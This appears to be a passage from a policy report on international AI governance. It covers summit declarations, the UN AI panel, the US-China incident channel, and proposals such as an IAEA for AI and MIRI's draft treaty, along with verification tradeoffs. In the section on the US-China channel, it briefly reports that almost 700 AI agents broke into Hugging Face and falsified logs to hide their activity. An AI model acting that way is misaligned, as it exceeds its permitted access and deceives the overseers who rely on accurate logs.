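Since 2023, governments have also endorsed a series of voluntary declarations. None provides for inspections.

| Declaration | Support | Position of the United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley AI summit, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Both endorsed it |
| Seoul AI summit, ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | The United States endorsed it; China did not |
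| Paris AI summit, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | China endorsed it; the United States did not |
| New Delhi AI summit, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Both endorsed it |
| American declaration on military AI, 2023 | Almost 60 countries | The United States wrote it; China has not endorsed it |
| A Coruña summit on military AI, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries present | Neither endorsed it |

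Britain and the United States both refused to sign the Paris declaration, for different reasons. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. The declaration involved no monitoring, so neither government refused because of inspections.

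China endorsed a general call for responsible military AI in The Hague in 2023 but not the more detailed text from Seoul the next year. By the A Coruña summit, the United States had also stopped supporting the summit series. More specific wording may have deterred some governments, as numerical targets seem to do in environmental treaties, but tension between the United States and its allies also made some hesitate.

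### The UN's scientific panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 in February 2026 to appoint a scientific panel on AI, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). China, Russia and many American allies voted in favour. The panel's 40 members review existing research and report each year. They have no right to enter a laboratory or demand a company's records.

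The American delegate nevertheless called the panel "a significant overreach" and said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence (AP, 2026). Her government evidently objects to some institutions whether or not they are intrusive, so removing inspections from an agreement would not address that objection.

The panel published its first findings on 1 July, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It warned that clear evidence of a risk may come too late to act on, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) describes how new co-chairs are preparing a second dialogue. The panel can give all governments the same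 scientific summary, but it cannot tell them whether a particular state is keeping its promises.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

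Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a threshold for notifying each other about them. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, breaking into computers in either country. Almost 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had recently broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity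 by falsifying logs.

Each government chooses what to report through the channel. If the United States reported ten incidents in a year and China reported none, US officials could not tell whether Chinese systems were safer, Chinese companies had failed to detect incidents, or the Chinese government had kept them secret. A report could also reveal what a system can do or which networks are vulnerable. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect such information, so even voluntary warnings involve a small tradeoff between transparency and security.

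After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced an understanding on military AI. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The second promise is much narrower. Neither appeared in any written statement from the talks, VOA reports. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

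The two governments have published no provisions for verifying these agreements. Human control would also be hard to verify. An inspector might confirm that an officer gave the final order, but not whether the officer had thought about it or simply accepted the machine's advice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on such advice under wartime pressure. The understanding therefore depends on each side's fear of an accidental war.

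Trump has sent mixed signals about limits on AI. In September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and was leading China by at least a year, and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After Shenzhen he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy "trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reports.

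China has been more favourable to international institutions. It voted for the UN panel, and in July 2025 it proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. After the September summit, its foreign ministry called for more exchanges and for countries to "seek consensus", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. These positions do not commit China to limit training or admit inspectors.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations allow (VOA). Bessent said American restrictions on China's access to chips were still tightening, so the United States is discussing shared risks with China while trying to slow it down.

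### The rival proposals

The table compares the main proposals by the danger each addresses and what its members would need to check. One of them, an agency modelled on the IAEA, could also help run some of the others.

| Proposal | Main harm | What members must detect | Who must join | Why they might accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad agreement with light reporting | Abuses of rights and common accidents | Whether governments pass laws and file reports | As many states as possible | Low cost and a voice in the rules |
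| Deep agreement between leading powers | A race in which both neglect safety | Hidden chips and banned training | The United States and China | Each could limit and observe the other |
| Duties that rise with compute | Dangerous training, wherever it happens | How large users employ their chips, and how many chips others have | States with frontier compute, then states that could acquire it | Light duties for most states |
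| An IAEA for AI | Weak national rules and secret training | Whether national regulators really check companies | States that make or import advanced chips | Access to chips and technical help |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Loss of control over superintelligence | Fairly small groups of chips and banned research | The United States and China, then almost everyone | Fear that nobody could control the result |

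### Broad agreements with light reporting

One argument for broad participation is fairness to states without compute, which a dangerous model could also harm. In the UN debate, Uruguay's delegate, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, called for "comprehensive international frameworks" that include developing countries fairly (UN). Light reporting requirements also suit harms such as discriminatory software, because the people affected can complain to courts or journalists without a foreign inspector.

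Critics object that reports from governments would not reveal a secret training run. Supporters can reply that a modest treaty can become deeper. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer set no limits on chemicals, but two years later its members added the Montreal Protocol, which did. The Biological Weapons Convention has not deepened in this way. Its members began to study verification in 1991 and still have no inspection system. AI is probably closer to the biological case, because inspecting a laboratory or data center may expose valuable secrets. A broad AI agreement might therefore gain members and reporting duties long before it gained effective inspections.

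### A deep agreement between the leading powers

The United States and China have most of the world's AI compute, so a treaty between them could restrain most frontier training without waiting for other states. Each would accept limits in return for limits on its rival. They would need at least a list of each other's chips and some way to check what large data centers compute.

Trump's refusal to "open it up" is the obvious objection, since a government that believes it is well ahead has little reason to show its rival where it stands. But that position can change. Moscow refused intrusive inspections for decades before accepting them in the late 1980s under a new leader. An American government could also become more interested in limits if China caught up or a serious accident frightened both countries.

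Supporters of a verified treaty could begin with measures that expose little, such as the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described. Officials would get to know each other and might agree on what counts as a dangerous result. But the exchange would be only a partial step towards a treaty, because it would not give either side practice in catching cheats.

### Duties that rise with compute

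Another design gives every state some duties but reserves the most demanding ones for states with frontier compute. For example, a country with fewer than 50,000 H100s might only register its chips, while a country with more would also admit inspectors and keep training records. The threshold would have to count chips that companies rent abroad, or a developer could split its work among several countries below the limit.

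This follows Gilligan's argument that giving countries different obligations can ease the tradeoff between breadth and depth. It also avoids spending inspectors' time on countries that could not break the main rule. The Montreal Protocol set a precedent by giving developing countries ten extra years to meet its early limits.

Opponents may object that inspection duties that rise with a state's compute would create two classes of members, as Brazil complains nuclear inspections do. But the NPT places the heaviest inspection duties on states without nuclear weapons. If duties rose with compute, the most powerful states would face the most inspection, and any state could change category as its compute grew. This difference does not answer the objection if the powerful states also keep models that others may not build. They would then need to offer something in return, such as access to those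 models or a date by which the same limits apply to everyone.

### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023, three leaders of OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for efforts to build superintelligence. Belfield has proposed an agency that would reward certified states with access to chips and leave detailed regulation to governments.

Dividing the work this way makes verification less intrusive. A national regulator could examine a company's code and tell the agency only that it had passed, so the code would not leave the country. The agency would then have to judge whether the regulator was competent and honest. A government that wanted to hide a military project could order its regulator to approve it, so certification protects better against careless companies than against a cheating state.

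The incentive is also weakest for the states whose compliance matters most. Malaysia or Brazil may need imported chips, but the United States controls much of the supply, and China is building its own. The agency could therefore attract many members without including the leading powers. Its supporters can point to the IAEA, which started in 1957, more than a decade before the NPT required most states to accept its inspections. An AI agency could likewise begin with technical help and common standards, then add inspections once the leading powers agreed to them. By then, though, companies might have built the systems the agency was supposed to prevent.

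### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025 aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until people know how to do so safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, far fewer than developers used for the most powerful systems of 2024, and monitors runs above 10²². Members would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI.

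Such a low limit requires close monitoring. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in 29 days, and satellites would probably miss the building that housed them. 100 H100s, which fit in a shipping container, would need less than ten months. The draft therefore requires members to declare and monitor any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. At that threshold, reaching the limit would take about five years. Banned research would be even harder to find, because a few people can develop a new algorithm without many chips.

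Critics can object that the treaty would require states to give up enormous benefits to avoid a danger that may not arise, and to allow surveillance that few governments would tolerate. MIRI's researchers accept that the political will does not exist yet. Their best reply is that a country would not benefit from building a system it could not control, so states would give up much less than it seems. A government that believed this would have reason to comply even without perfect verification, but one that thought it could control the system would still be tempted to cheat.

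Some politicians already support banning superintelligence. In November 2026 the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to ban it and to pause advanced AI development, VOA reports. She was responding to an essay by Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who found it hard to imagine humans staying in control of a vastly more capable system. But she is only one legislator, and a treaty would need many votes in the Senate.

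### Slowing development without banning it

The title of a July 2026 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", refers to the idea of slowing frontier AI. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI is starting to help improve itself across the industry, which could leave less time to deal with its risks. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

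Evaluators could start before governments agreed on a treaty, and a company could choose people it trusted with its secrets. But because the company chose them, their presence in California might do little to reassure China. A binding limit on pace would need much the same verification as a limit on training. If members agreed that their largest training runs could at most double in size each year, inspectors would have to know how large each run was and whether members were hiding others.

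Pacing may still be easier to accept than a permanent ban, because everyone could continue to develop AI. But the leading companies would keep their lead, and competitors might suspect them of using safety as an excuse to protect it. A company can partly ease that suspicion by accepting restrictions before its rivals do. China would probably want more than that, since equal rates of growth would preserve the large American advantage in compute.

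### Whether any acceptable verification would be enough

Some people doubt that governments will ever accept verification strong enough for a deep AI agreement. Trump gave a reason for this doubt after the Shenzhen summit, when he said that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd). The more a state expects to gain by secretly winning, the harder that state is to deter.

In the worked example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal can quickly become impossible as state B gains more from arming. B has a conflict value of 7 once it has armed, and deterring it requires at least a 0.57 chance of detecting a failed attempt. If arming raised that value to 8, the required chance would be 0.85. At 9, even certain detection of every failed attempt would not deter B, because it might succeed on its first try. Better inspection technology cannot solve this problem if one success is decisive.

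An agreement can limit something that outsiders can check before the decisive point. Negotiators left underground tests out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty and counted silos instead of missiles in SALT I. An AI agreement could limit the number of chips in each country or the power supply of large data centers, without inspectors checking what each chip computes. Inspectors would see fewer secrets, and a state would need much longer to acquire the means to cheat. But the limit would also restrict harmless work and become less effective as algorithms improved.

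Others argue that rules are worth having even when verification is weak. Suppose ten developers each have a 2 percent chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. The chance of at least one accident is about 18 percent. If seven of them follow an unverified safety rule that halves their risk, the chance falls to about 12 percent. The three that ignore the rule reduce its benefit but do not eliminate it. This is a good argument for sharing safety tests and incident reports now.

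The argument is weaker for a system so dangerous that nobody should build it. If three of the ten developers ignored an unverified ban, the restraint of the other seven might only delay the harm. The seven could also fall behind and abandon the ban. Supporters can reply that even a delay gives researchers time to develop better safeguards, and that a rule helps employees recognise and report violations. Both benefits depend on enough developers complying voluntarily, and the pressure to break the rule would grow as developers came to believe their rivals were close to success.
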